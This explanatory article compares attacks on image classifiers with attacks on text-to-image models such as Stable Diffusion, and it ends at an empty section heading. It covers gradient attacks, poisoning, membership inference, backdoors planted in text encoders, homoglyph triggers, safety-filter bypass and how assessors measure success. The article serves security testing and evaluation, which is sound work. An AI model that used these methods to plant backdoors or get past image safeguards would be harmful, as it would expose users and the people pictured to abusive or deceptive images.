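# Security and misuse of text-to-image models, compared with attacks on image classifiers

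## How classifiers and text-to-image models work, and the attacks known from classifiers

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, DALL-E, Imagen and Midjourney. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label, such as "panda" or "stop sign", from a fixed set. Researchers first studied attacks on machine learning in spam filters and later in image classifiers. They now use the terms developed in that work (adversarial example, membership inference, poisoning, backdoor) for text-to-image models too.

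The notion of an attack used for classifiers has to be changed to fit text-to-image models. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, which anyone can check. A text-to-image model doesn't produce a label, and the same prompt normally yields a different picture each time. Users can also make harmful pictures without any attack, using a model that works exactly as its developers built it. This is usually called misuse.

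### From an image to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a long list of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write a classifier as a function $F_\Theta$ that turns a list of $N$ numbers into a list of $M$ numbers. The $N$ inputs are the pixel values, and the $M$ outputs are scores, one for each class. The function computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds fixed offsets, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. A final function, the softmax, converts the last results into probabilities that add up to 1. For a photograph of a panda, the scores might be 0.90 for "panda", 0.06 for "bear" and small values for the other classes. The label is the class with the highest score.

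The weights, written $\Theta$, come from training. Developers collect images with their correct labels, choose a loss (a measure of how far the predictions are from those labels) and adjust the weights step by step to reduce the total loss. They then measure accuracy on a validation set of images kept out of training. High accuracy shows that the network does well on images like those in the set. It doesn't show how the network handles kinds of input that the set lacks, and backdoors exploit this gap.

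The scores can reveal more than the label does. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) observe that models often behave differently on their training records than on new ones. A common reason is overfitting, where a model matches its training examples more closely than the general pattern behind them. An outsider who can read the scores can sometimes measure the difference.

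### From a prompt to an image

This section follows Stable Diffusion through its stages because its developers published it in full and most experimenters use it. It is based on latent diffusion, a method Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues presented in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture is left. This is slow when the model works on the pixels of a full-size image. Rombach and colleagues cite 25 to 1,000 sequential runs of the network for one sample, and about five days on one high-end graphics processor for 50,000 samples.

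Latent diffusion models run the diffusion process in a smaller space. An encoder network compresses each image to a coarser grid of numbers, called the latent representation, and a decoder network turns the grid back into a full image. With a reduction factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The compression removes fine detail that people barely notice, so the diffusion model only has to learn what remains.

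When a user types a prompt such as "a boat on a lake", it goes first to the text encoder. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) explains that the encoder converts the letters to lower case, cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), pads the sequence to a fixed length and computes an embedding, a set of numbers that represents the text. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) shows that swapping one letter for a lookalike from another script can change the resulting picture, because the encoder works from character codes rather than the look of the letters.

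The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for images. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images and captions from the internet so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. According to the developers' card on Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1* page, the text encoder was already trained, and the developers left it unchanged while they trained the rest of the model. The original method of Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and image generator together. Anyone who builds on a pretrained encoder has to trust its supplier, and Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting planted their backdoor in this component.

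Then the removal of noise begins. The program fills the latent grid with random numbers, and a network of a type known as a U-Net estimates which part of the grid's content is noise. A scheduling rule takes away some of that noise, the U-Net makes a new estimate, and so on. The text steers every round through a mechanism called cross-attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

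The queries $Q$ come from the current state of the image, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the encoded text. The length of the query and key vectors, $d$, is used only to keep the numbers in a convenient range. For each place in the grid, the model compares the query with the key of every token, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the tokens' values. A region where a hull is forming can therefore draw mostly on the token "boat".

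After the last round, the decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass. Because the process starts from random numbers, running the same prompt again gives a different picture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, therefore define a text-to-image model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over images, whereas a classifier is a function from an image to a label. The randomness makes it harder to compare prompts in experiments. Stable Diffusion lets experimenters fix the random start by choosing a seed, so they can test two prompts under equal conditions. DALL-E 2 had no such setting when Struppek and colleagues tested it, and they could not reliably quantify the effects of their changes on that model.

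The last stage is a safety filter that checks the finished picture. The filter had no documentation, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reconstructs it from the public code of version 1.4. CLIP's image encoder computes an embedding of the picture. The filter then calculates the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point in the same direction) between this embedding and each of 17 others, which the developers computed in advance from short texts naming unsafe concepts. Each concept has its own threshold, and the filter discards the picture if any similarity exceeds its threshold. If the picture comes close to a concept on a separate "special care" list, the filter becomes stricter by lowering all 17 thresholds. The filter is in effect an image classifier with two labels, allowed and forbidden, so the older attacks on classifiers are directly relevant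 to it.

### The training loss

The U-Net learns to recognize noise from examples in which the correct answer is available, because the training program added the noise itself. At each training step the program takes an image with its caption, compresses the image to its latent form $z_0$, picks a step number $t$ at random between 1 and some maximum $T$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes image and noise:

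$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so $z_t$ ranges from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. Where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the encoded caption, and has to predict $\epsilon$. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

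$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the caption, $\tau(y)$ is its embedding from the text encoder, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net's prediction, where $\theta$ is the weights that training adjusts. The double bars with the small 2s mean the sum of the squared differences between each number in the true noise and the matching number in the predicted noise. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images and their captions, the random noise and the step numbers. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) calls the version of this formula without text a simple mean-squared error between the true noise and the predicted noise.

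The noise-prediction loss simplifies a more elaborate one, whose derivation Truong, Dang and Le (2024) retrace in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*. Training should make the real images as probable as possible under the model. That probability can't be computed directly, so training maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm. The bound splits into terms for the separate steps, and each of the terms that matter measures how far the model's denoising step diverges from the ideal one. Both steps are Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, so the divergence depends only on the distance between their centers, which is the error in the predicted noise multiplied by a factor that varies with $t$. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Ho and colleagues dropped this factor and got better images. Without it, steps with very little noise count for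 less, so training concentrates on the harder, noisier ones.

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute this loss for a single picture. An attacker can then use the loss much like a classifier's confidence score, as a number that may differ between training images and other images.

### Autoregressive image models

Some generators are autoregressive models, which don't use diffusion. They produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word. At each step, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece and selects one. Rombach and colleagues note that generating an image's many pixels in sequence took so much computation that early models were limited to low resolutions. Later designs first compress the image into a grid of codes from a fixed list, then predict the codes. Researchers extended this approach to text-to-image generation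 by treating text and image codes together. Because these models add no noise, they have no diffusion loss, and a test that relies on that loss needs a substitute, such as the probability the model gives to a sequence of codes.

An assessor in 2026 may meet either kind. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, describe diffusion models guided by text or other input as widely used in commercial applications, and *Disciplined Diffusion* (May 2026), on preventing unsafe pictures, still deals with diffusion models. OpenAI, however, described the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 as autoregressive. It helps to find out early which kind a system is, because the large majority of published measurements come from diffusion models.

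### The four attacks, as researchers defined them on classifiers

An attacker's options depend on how much of the model they can access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and internal values, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. For diffusion models, Wei and colleagues add a gray-box setting, in which the attacker can read the partly denoised results between steps but not the weights. They call the black-box setting the most difficult and the most realistic. That description fits a commercial service behind a website, but attackers normally have white-box access to Stable Diffusion because anyone can download its weights.

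An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker changes slightly, after training, so that the model gives an output he wants. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ return $l$:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

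The second condition only keeps the $m$ pixel values within their legal range. Changes too small to see made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a series of different pictures "ostrich". Random noise did far less damage. Handwritten digits with so much noise that people could hardly read them were still labeled correctly 51 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for digits with the crafted changes. Images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data, though the success rate ranged from 2 to 87 percent among six small digit classifiers.

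*Membership inference* means deciding whether a given item was in a model's training data. Shokri and colleagues did this with only black-box access to classifiers they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. On models trained on 10,000 retail transaction records, their median accuracy was 94 percent for Google's service and 74 percent for Amazon's. The harm is clearest in medicine. If a clinic trained a model on patients with a certain disease, proof that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

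*Poisoning* means changing the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the classic form, in which an attacker injects crafted samples into the training set to make the trained model mislabel as many inputs as possible. The idea predates modern neural networks; Gu and colleagues trace it to attempts to make spam filters block legitimate mail. A small amount of poison may be enough. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts an experiment by Biggio and colleagues in which one bad training item raised the error of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to between 15 and 20 percent on handwritten digits. The attacker needed full knowledge of the algorithm and the training data.

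A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu and colleagues, whose paper began this line of work on neural networks, built a classifier for American traffic signs that labeled a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it carried a particular sticker. Its accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1 percent, so a customer who tested it on clean images would have found nothing wrong. People often discuss backdoors together with data poisoning, which is only one way to plant them. An attacker who controls the training can also alter the training procedure or set the weights by hand.

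### Two literatures of unequal size

By 2022 researchers had a decade of such results on classifiers and very few on text-to-image models. Struppek and colleagues wrote in their homoglyph paper that various attacks had been studied on traditional models but only a few on multimodal ones, which combine text and images. They listed four such studies. Carlini and Terzis had poisoned and backdoored models of CLIP's type, Hintersdorf and colleagues had shown that CLIP leaks private information about its training data, Millière had steered image generators with invented words, and Struppek's own group had backdoored text encoders. In the backdoor paper, Struppek and colleagues also called the security of text-to-image models "neglected so far". People who present a new attack have some reason to stress how little work exists, but the short list supports their claim, especially since two of its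 four entries concern CLIP rather than an image generator.

Two years later, there was enough research to survey. In August 2024, Truong and colleagues stated that no earlier survey had covered the security of diffusion models, and sorted the attacks into backdoors, membership inference and adversarial attacks. By September 2025, Wei and colleagues could compare their own survey with three earlier ones. Theirs covers privacy, robustness, safety, fairness, copyright and truthfulness. Zhang and colleagues collected 98 papers in a survey that they kept updating into 2025.

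That last figure could understate or overstate the amount of research on attacks. Zhang and colleagues excluded papers without peer review, although much of the work in this field circulates as preprints. They also counted papers on fairness, factual accuracy, explainability, benchmarks and applications, most of which have little to do with attacks. Their table lists eight papers under robustness, the heading that corresponds to adversarial examples.

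Seven of those eight tested Stable Diffusion. Zhang and colleagues say that the attacks targeted only the text encoder, but one of the eight also targeted the denoising process. They suggest that denoising was neglected because an attacker would have to trace gradients, which measure how a change at the start affects the result, back through what may be hundreds of steps, and the gradients shrink towards zero along the way. Seven papers looked for the worst case, and one estimated how often random small changes to a prompt alter the output, which is closer to what a system's operator would want to know. Researchers had hardly studied how large a change an input can bear before any adversarial example exists, although this is a standard question for classifiers. Part of the difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure a small change in the meaning of a sentence, whereas a change in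 an image has an obvious size, the $\|r\|_2$ of Szegedy and colleagues.

Other areas have similar gaps. Most backdoor studies in the collection use fixed triggers, although work on classifiers had moved on to triggers that vary in pattern and position. Privacy researchers have mainly studied memorized images, membership inference and the extraction of training images. They have less often studied how to copy a whole model through its outputs or infer general facts about the training data, such as its ratio of men to women.

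Research on classifiers continues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing such perturbations and cites many attacks, defenses and attempted explanations since. Defenses for text-to-image models are newer than the attacks, and Wei and colleagues describe them as still in early development. A recent example, the method in *Disciplined Diffusion*, leaves CLIP's text encoder unchanged and adds a small network after it. The method judges each prompt against whole sets of harmless and harmful concepts, whereas earlier filters compared a prompt with one concept at a time. Its first line of defense is therefore at the text encoder, the component that all eight robustness papers targeted.

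## Deciding who the attacker is and what counts as success

A test of a text-to-image system is useful only if it addresses a realistic harm. Security engineers therefore start with a threat model, a short description of the attacker, the victim, the attacker's access and the harm. Suppose a test shows that anyone with a model's weights can recover one of its training photographs. This is alarming if the developer has published the weights, but much less so if they stay on a guarded server.

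In attacks on classifiers, the roles of attacker and victim rarely change. The attacker is usually an outsider who wants a wrong label or private data. The victims are the operator, the people who rely on the label, or the people whose records are in the training data.

The user of a generator can be the victim. In the threat model of Struppek and colleagues, the attacker takes a clean text encoder, uses an ordinary collection of English text to train a backdoor into it, and offers it online, perhaps under an address that resembles the original's. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the program the victim will load it into. The user can also be the attacker, for instance by asking a service for pictures that its operator forbids. Many of the people at risk don't use the model and may never have heard of it, such as those whose photographs are in the training data or whose faces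 appear in fabricated pictures.

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" do not fully describe an attacker's access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates what attackers know from what they can do. An attacker may be able to change training data, weights, source code or the inputs to a finished model, or may only be able to send queries. Even an attacker who can do little may know a lot about the model. A customer of an image service can only send prompts, but if the operator built the service on a public model, the customer can download the same weights, use them to search for an effective prompt, and then submit it to the service. Vassilev and colleagues describe this route for language models, where inputs found on open models often work on closed ones. An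 assessor who tests a service built on a public model only through its website will underestimate the attacker.

The table gives the usual threat model for each attack. It includes protective perturbations, which are small changes that artists and other owners make to their images to make it harder for models to learn from or edit them.

| Attack | Attacker | Victim | Access needed | Success on a classifier | Success on a generator |
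|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Outsider or user | Operator, or anyone who relies on the output | Control of an input; weights make the search easier | Wrong label after a small change | Picture that no longer fits the prompt after a small change |
| Safeguard bypass | User | People pictured, viewers, operator | Prompts, or weights from which to remove the safeguard | Forbidden item labeled as allowed | Forbidden picture reaches the user |
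| Misuse without a technical attack | User | People pictured, viewers | Ordinary use | No close counterpart, since the label is correct | Harmful picture from a model that works as built |
| Membership inference | Outsider | People or owners behind the training data | Queries; weights for tests that use the loss | True and false positive rates, from confidence scores | The same rates, from the loss or the outputs |
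| Extraction | Outsider or user | People or owners behind the training data | Queries; weights help | Recognizable reconstruction of a training input | Picture within a set distance of a training image |
| Poisoning | Anyone who can place data in the training set | Developer and users | Part of the training data | More errors, in general or on chosen inputs | Wrong or degraded pictures, in general or for chosen prompts |
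| Backdoor | Supplier of data, code or a model | Developer and users | Training data, training process or weights, and usually the later input | Attacker's label on inputs with the trigger, normal accuracy on the rest | Attacker's content when the prompt has the trigger, normal pictures otherwise |
| Protective perturbation | Owner of the images | Developer who uses them without permission | The owner's own files, before publication | Poor accuracy after training on the altered images | Poor imitation of the owner's work, or a failed edit |

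In the last row, "attacker" describes a technical role and implies no moral judgment. Many people would call the developer the wrongdoer. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that artists' tools help protect copyright, but warn that people with worse intentions could use the same tools to do damage.

The backdoor row includes the word "usually" because, unlike with a classifier, the victim of an attack on a generator may supply the trigger. In their chapter on predictive systems, which include classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues state that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the later input, because someone has to add the trigger to that input, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. Zhang and colleagues describe a backdoor in a generator that adds a Starbucks logo when the prompt contains the word "coffee", so anyone who asks for a cup of coffee activates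 it. For rarer triggers, Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a malicious tool that offers to improve users' prompts and secretly inserts the trigger character.

### Why a generator needs a judge

For a classifier, the attack success rate is a simple fraction. If 100 altered stop signs go in and 83 come out as "speed limit", the rate is 83 percent. A generator has no single correct output to compare with. Countless different pictures would suit "a boat on a lake", and the model draws a new one each time. Zhang and colleagues accordingly define the damage from an altered prompt as the distance between two distributions of pictures, the one that the original prompt produces and the one that the altered prompt produces. Nobody can observe a whole distribution, so experimenters generate a sample and use a judge, human or automatic, to decide what each picture contains:

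$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}J(y_{ij})$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $k$ is the number of pictures per prompt, and $J(y_{ij})$ is 1 if the judge finds the attacker's content in picture $j$ from prompt $i$, and 0 otherwise.

An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on details of the measurement that a headline figure can hide. Suppose an attack produces the forbidden content in 10 percent of pictures. If the experimenter makes ten pictures per prompt and counts the prompt as a success when at least one contains that content, the expected rate is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent. Both figures are legitimate, but the higher one is more relevant to a user who can generate ten pictures, and the lower one to a victim who will see only one. The assessor also needs a baseline from unaltered prompts. If a model already omits the boat from 8 percent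 of pictures that should include one, any attack meant to remove boats will look more effective than it is.

Papers differ in how they judge whether an attack succeeded. Zhang and colleagues review an attack by Du's group that counts as successful when a separate image classifier no longer recognizes the requested object in the picture. Yang's group wanted to replace one object with another, so they used object detectors to count how often the old object was missing and how often the new one was present. They also reported a CLIP score. The rates from these two experiments can't be compared directly.

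Struppek and colleagues thought a success rate described a backdoored generator poorly, and they first measured its text encoder. They computed the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of paired prompts containing the trigger, subtracted the same average for clean prompts, and divided the result by the variance of the clean similarities. If the backdoor replaces every triggered prompt with one fixed description, the triggered embeddings become nearly identical and the score is high. The score tests the encoder precisely, but an assessor still has to look at the generated images to learn what a user would see.

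### CLIP similarity and Fréchet inception distance

CLIP similarity is the most common automatic measure of whether a picture fits a text. CLIP's two encoders turn the text $x$ and the picture $y$ into embeddings $E_T(x)$ and $E_I(y)$, and the score is the cosine similarity between them:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{E_T(x)\cdot E_I(y)}{\|E_T(x)\|\,\|E_I(y)\|}$$

A successful attack should make the generated image less similar to the original prompt, or more similar to a description of what the attacker wants. Even good matches have similarity scores well below 1, so a score such as 0.27 is hard to interpret without scores for comparable clean images.

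CLIP is better at recognizing which things are in a picture than how they relate. "A dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" can get similar scores for the same picture. Writing in a picture can also raise its similarity to a prompt with the same words, even if the object they name is missing. A more serious problem for security tests is that Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, so CLIP-based scoring may share the weakness under test. If an assessor scores a backdoored model with its own altered encoder, the trigger changes the text embedding in the same way for generation and scoring, and the attacker's picture may seem to fit the prompt well. The assessor should use a clean encoder, preferably from another model family, and compare the picture with the prompt as a person would read it, without lookalike characters.

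A similar problem arises when attackers search for prompts that maximize the same score later used to measure success. The search may produce images that get high CLIP scores but look wrong to people.

Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares two collections of pictures. It is mainly a check on quality, and in a backdoor experiment it can show whether the altered model still makes normal pictures from clean prompts. A classifier called Inception converts each picture into a list of features. The evaluator computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ (how the features vary, separately and together) for the real pictures, marked $r$, and for the generated ones, marked $g$:

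$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower value is better, and 0 means the two collections have the same means and covariances.

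FID doesn't measure the quality of individual pictures or whether a picture fits its prompt. If one picture in a thousand turns into something vile, the mean moves by only a thousandth of the distance between that picture and the one it replaced, and the formula squares this small shift. If the evaluator uses only clean prompts, FID can't show what a backdoor does, because no prompt contains its trigger. A model that returned exact copies of all its training pictures would get a perfect 0 against the training set, although it would be the worst possible model for the privacy of the people in those pictures. Small samples also inflate FID, so two values are comparable only if they come from equally large collections and the same reference pictures.

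### Human and automatic raters

Human raters can judge what usually matters, such as whether a picture shows a recognizable person in a sexual scene, but they are slow, and some of the material distresses them. They also disagree about what is violent or degrading, and raw agreement rates can overstate how consistent they are. Two raters who each flag 5 percent of pictures at random will agree on $0.95^2+0.05^2$, or 90.5 percent, of them. A fair evaluation reports agreement beyond chance and the exact instructions, and keeps raters from knowing which pictures came from the attack. For extraction, raters need to see the training image beside the output, because they can't otherwise recognize a copy.

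Automatic raters include object detectors, classifiers for nudity or violence, and models that answer questions about a picture. They can go through thousands of pictures, but even a fairly accurate one distorts the measured rate when the content is rare. If 50 of 10,000 pictures are forbidden, a rater that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others will flag 244 pictures, 45 correctly and 199 wrongly. That gives an apparent rate of 2.4 percent when the true rate is 0.5 percent. People can correct for this by checking a random sample of the flagged pictures and another of the unflagged ones.

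The rater should also be independent of the system under test. If a service blocks pictures with a nudity classifier and the assessor counts failures with the same classifier, every picture that got past the safeguard will count as harmless and the measured failure rate will be zero. Vassilev and colleagues raise a related concern that a language model monitoring another language model may fail on the same inputs. Adversarial examples can also fool automatic raters. If an attacker optimizes a prompt until a classifier no longer detects a dog in the generated picture, the picture may still show one.

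### Three deployments

An assessor can also use a threat model to decide what to test first. For example, a public website might let anyone type a prompt and receive a picture, using a model that its operator trained on images from the web and whose weights are private. The most likely attacker is a user, who needs only the prompt box, and the most serious harm is to people outside the service. The assessor should first test the safeguards, using both plain requests for forbidden pictures and requests designed to get past the checks. A tester who tries only elaborate attacks may miss that a plain request works. Extraction should be tested next, because users can send many prompts and save the results. Membership inference can be tested later if the training images were public and nobody would suffer from being known to appear in them. A backdoor through poisoned web data is also possible,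 and testing for it becomes more urgent if the operator can't tell where the data came from. Vassilev and colleagues explain that data publishers often distribute lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace the content.

Suppose a greeting-card company builds a downloaded model into its product. Customers choose from a menu of themes and can't type their own prompts, so there is little room for misuse through prompts. But the company had no control over how the model was made, and its customers would see any offensive picture it produced. The assessor should first check where the files came from and then look for backdoors. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can show that the download matches what the supplier published, but not that the supplier was honest. Good pictures from clean prompts, or a good FID, are weak evidence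 that the model has no backdoor, because Struppek and colleagues designed their attack to preserve both. They add that applications normally use a pretrained encoder unchanged, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive further training. If the company later adds a free text box, testing the safeguards becomes urgent too.

The third deployment is a clinic that fine-tunes a public model on photographs of its patients' skin to make illustrations for students. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection.) The potential victims are the patients, who don't use the system. The attacker might be a student with access to the prompt box or someone who obtains the weights. Privacy tests come first, and the assessor has to run them on the fine-tuned model because the public base model was not trained on the clinic's photographs. Membership inference is urgent because being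 in the collection reveals a diagnosis, and Truong and colleagues consider the attack especially dangerous in such cases. Extraction is urgent because a near-copy could show an identifiable patient. If a company had instead trained the model on staff portraits from its own website, membership would reveal nothing new, and the main worry would be new pictures of those employees in invented scenes. Neither privacy test measures that harm, so the assessor would have to prompt the model for such scenes and have people judge the likeness.

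In all three cases, the assessor should also repeat the most important test with more access than the expected attacker has. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study them is to measure how well a system and its defenses perform in the worst case. For the clinic, the white-box result indicates how much harm an attacker could do with a stolen copy of the weights.

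### What NIST's taxonomy adds for generators

NIST first published its taxonomy of AI attacks in January 2024. The current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025, and NIST's catalog entry mentions a corrected file from that April. This edition has separate chapters for predictive and generative systems. In the predictive chapter, attackers may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong results (a violation of integrity), or learn private information. The generative chapter keeps these three goals and adds "misuse enablement", in which an attacker deliberately gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the system. The 2024 edition called the corresponding class "abuse". In *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, Vassilev told SC Media that the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards.

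The added goal brings the safeguard bypass in the table into a security standard, but it is narrower than misuse in the ordinary sense. Neither someone who makes degrading pictures of a classmate with an unrestricted model nor a user whose harmful request is let through by a weak safeguard is an attacker in this taxonomy, because neither has circumvented anything. An assessor using only NIST's categories could therefore find no successful attack on a system that produces a great deal of harm, so ordinary misuse has its own row in the table.

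NIST may also treat the two kinds of harm separately in its incident guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The generative chapter also sorts attacks by the user's role. In "direct prompting" attacks, the main user is the attacker. In "indirect prompt injection", a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the system will read, and the main user is often the victim. A plain text-to-image model reads only the prompt, so indirect injection matters mostly for products that look up outside material before generating an image. Another category, "fine-tuning circumvention", covers further training that removes a model's safety measures, which anyone who can download the weights can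 attempt. Vassilev and colleagues also include PromptStealer, which uses a captioning model and a classifier to reconstruct the prompt behind an image. The victim is the prompt's author, who may have been selling it.

Most of the chapter's examples concern language models. Wei and colleagues, who write only about diffusion models, make a distinction that helps apply the categories to image generators. An ordinary adversarial attack aims to produce an incorrect picture, while a jailbreak, their word for a safeguard bypass, aims to produce an unsafe one. The two need different judges, since a picture can follow its prompt perfectly and still be forbidden. The taxonomy offers little help with choosing those judges, because its section on benchmarks lists sets of test requests for jailbreaks and tools for testing AI agents but describes none for image generators.

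## Testing how small changes to the input alter the image

Researchers have a standard way to test classifiers for adversarial examples, with a formula for altering the picture, a numerical limit on the size of the change, and public leaderboards that rank models by how well they resist these attacks. Testing a text-to-image model requires a substitute for each of these, and the substitutes are less reliable.

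### The gradient attack on classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would alter a label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy later showed that a single step often does the job:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss would rise as each color value in the picture increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, whichever increases the loss.

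The attack works because a picture contains many values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 values. Suppose the gradient has size 0.01 for each value and $\varepsilon$ is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing one value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss adds only about 0.0003, but changing all of them this way adds nearly 1. If each value moved up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects would cancel and the loss would typically change by about 0.017. This is one reason random noise did so little damage in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

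A single large step assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way. The iterated attack, known as projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k),y)\big)\Big)$$

The operation $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original picture $x$ or left the legal range.

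Testers often set the limit $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, so no color value may change by more than 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This limit keeps the correct label the same. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after each pixel shifts by 3 percent, so any other label is an error. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the panda with a bus, and the label "bus" would be correct.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly however an attacker changes them within this limit. Testers usually measure it with AutoAttack, which *RobustBench*, the project behind the best-known leaderboard, describes as an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. The measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the classifier on pictures where these attacks failed.

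Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined all 186 hardened classifiers on the leaderboard. The best one for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 labeled 75.28 percent of pictures correctly under attack. Without an attack it reached 93.6 percent, almost 6 percentage points below the best unhardened model's 99.5 percent. The 98 hardened models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 averaged 53 percent under attack. Bunzel complains that papers on hardened models rarely state the loss of ordinary accuracy, so an assessor who is offered a hardened image generator should ask how much the hardening reduces its ordinary performance.

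In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used a large version of CLIP, without hardening, to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. Its accuracy fell from 76.4 percent to 0.0 at an $\varepsilon$ of 2/255. This matters for generators too, since many automatic judges and Stable Diffusion's safety filter rely on CLIP's image encoder.

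### What changes when the input is text

A tester can add 0.031 to a pixel's red value but can change a prompt only by whole characters or words. The text encoder converts each token to numbers, so gradients still exist, but a small step from one token's numbers usually ends at a point that matches no token. Attackers therefore try many replacement characters or words, keep the most damaging one and repeat, sometimes using the gradient to choose which candidates to try first.

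The usual substitute for pixel distance is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. It does not account for meaning. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a red ball" and "a red bell", which differ by one letter but describe different things. "Sofa" and "couch" mean the same but are four edits apart. Replacing whole words can also change the meaning of a sentence, as it did in 56.5 percent of such attacks in an experiment cited by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. They prefer to change single characters and forbid changes that create a new English word, which rules out turning "ball" into "bell".

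With a classifier, a new label within the limit is an error by design. A generator that draws a bell when the prompt contains "bell" has made no mistake. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues express the worst case as

$$\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\gamma} D\big(P(Y\mid x)\,\big\|\,P(Y\mid x')\big)$$

where $d$ is the difference in meaning between the prompts $x$ and $x'$, $\gamma$ is the largest difference the tester allows, and $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions of pictures are. The formula looks like the classifier test, but the tester has to choose both $d$ and $D$. If $d$ allows "bell" as a small change from "ball", the test will count correct pictures as failures.

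### The homoglyph study

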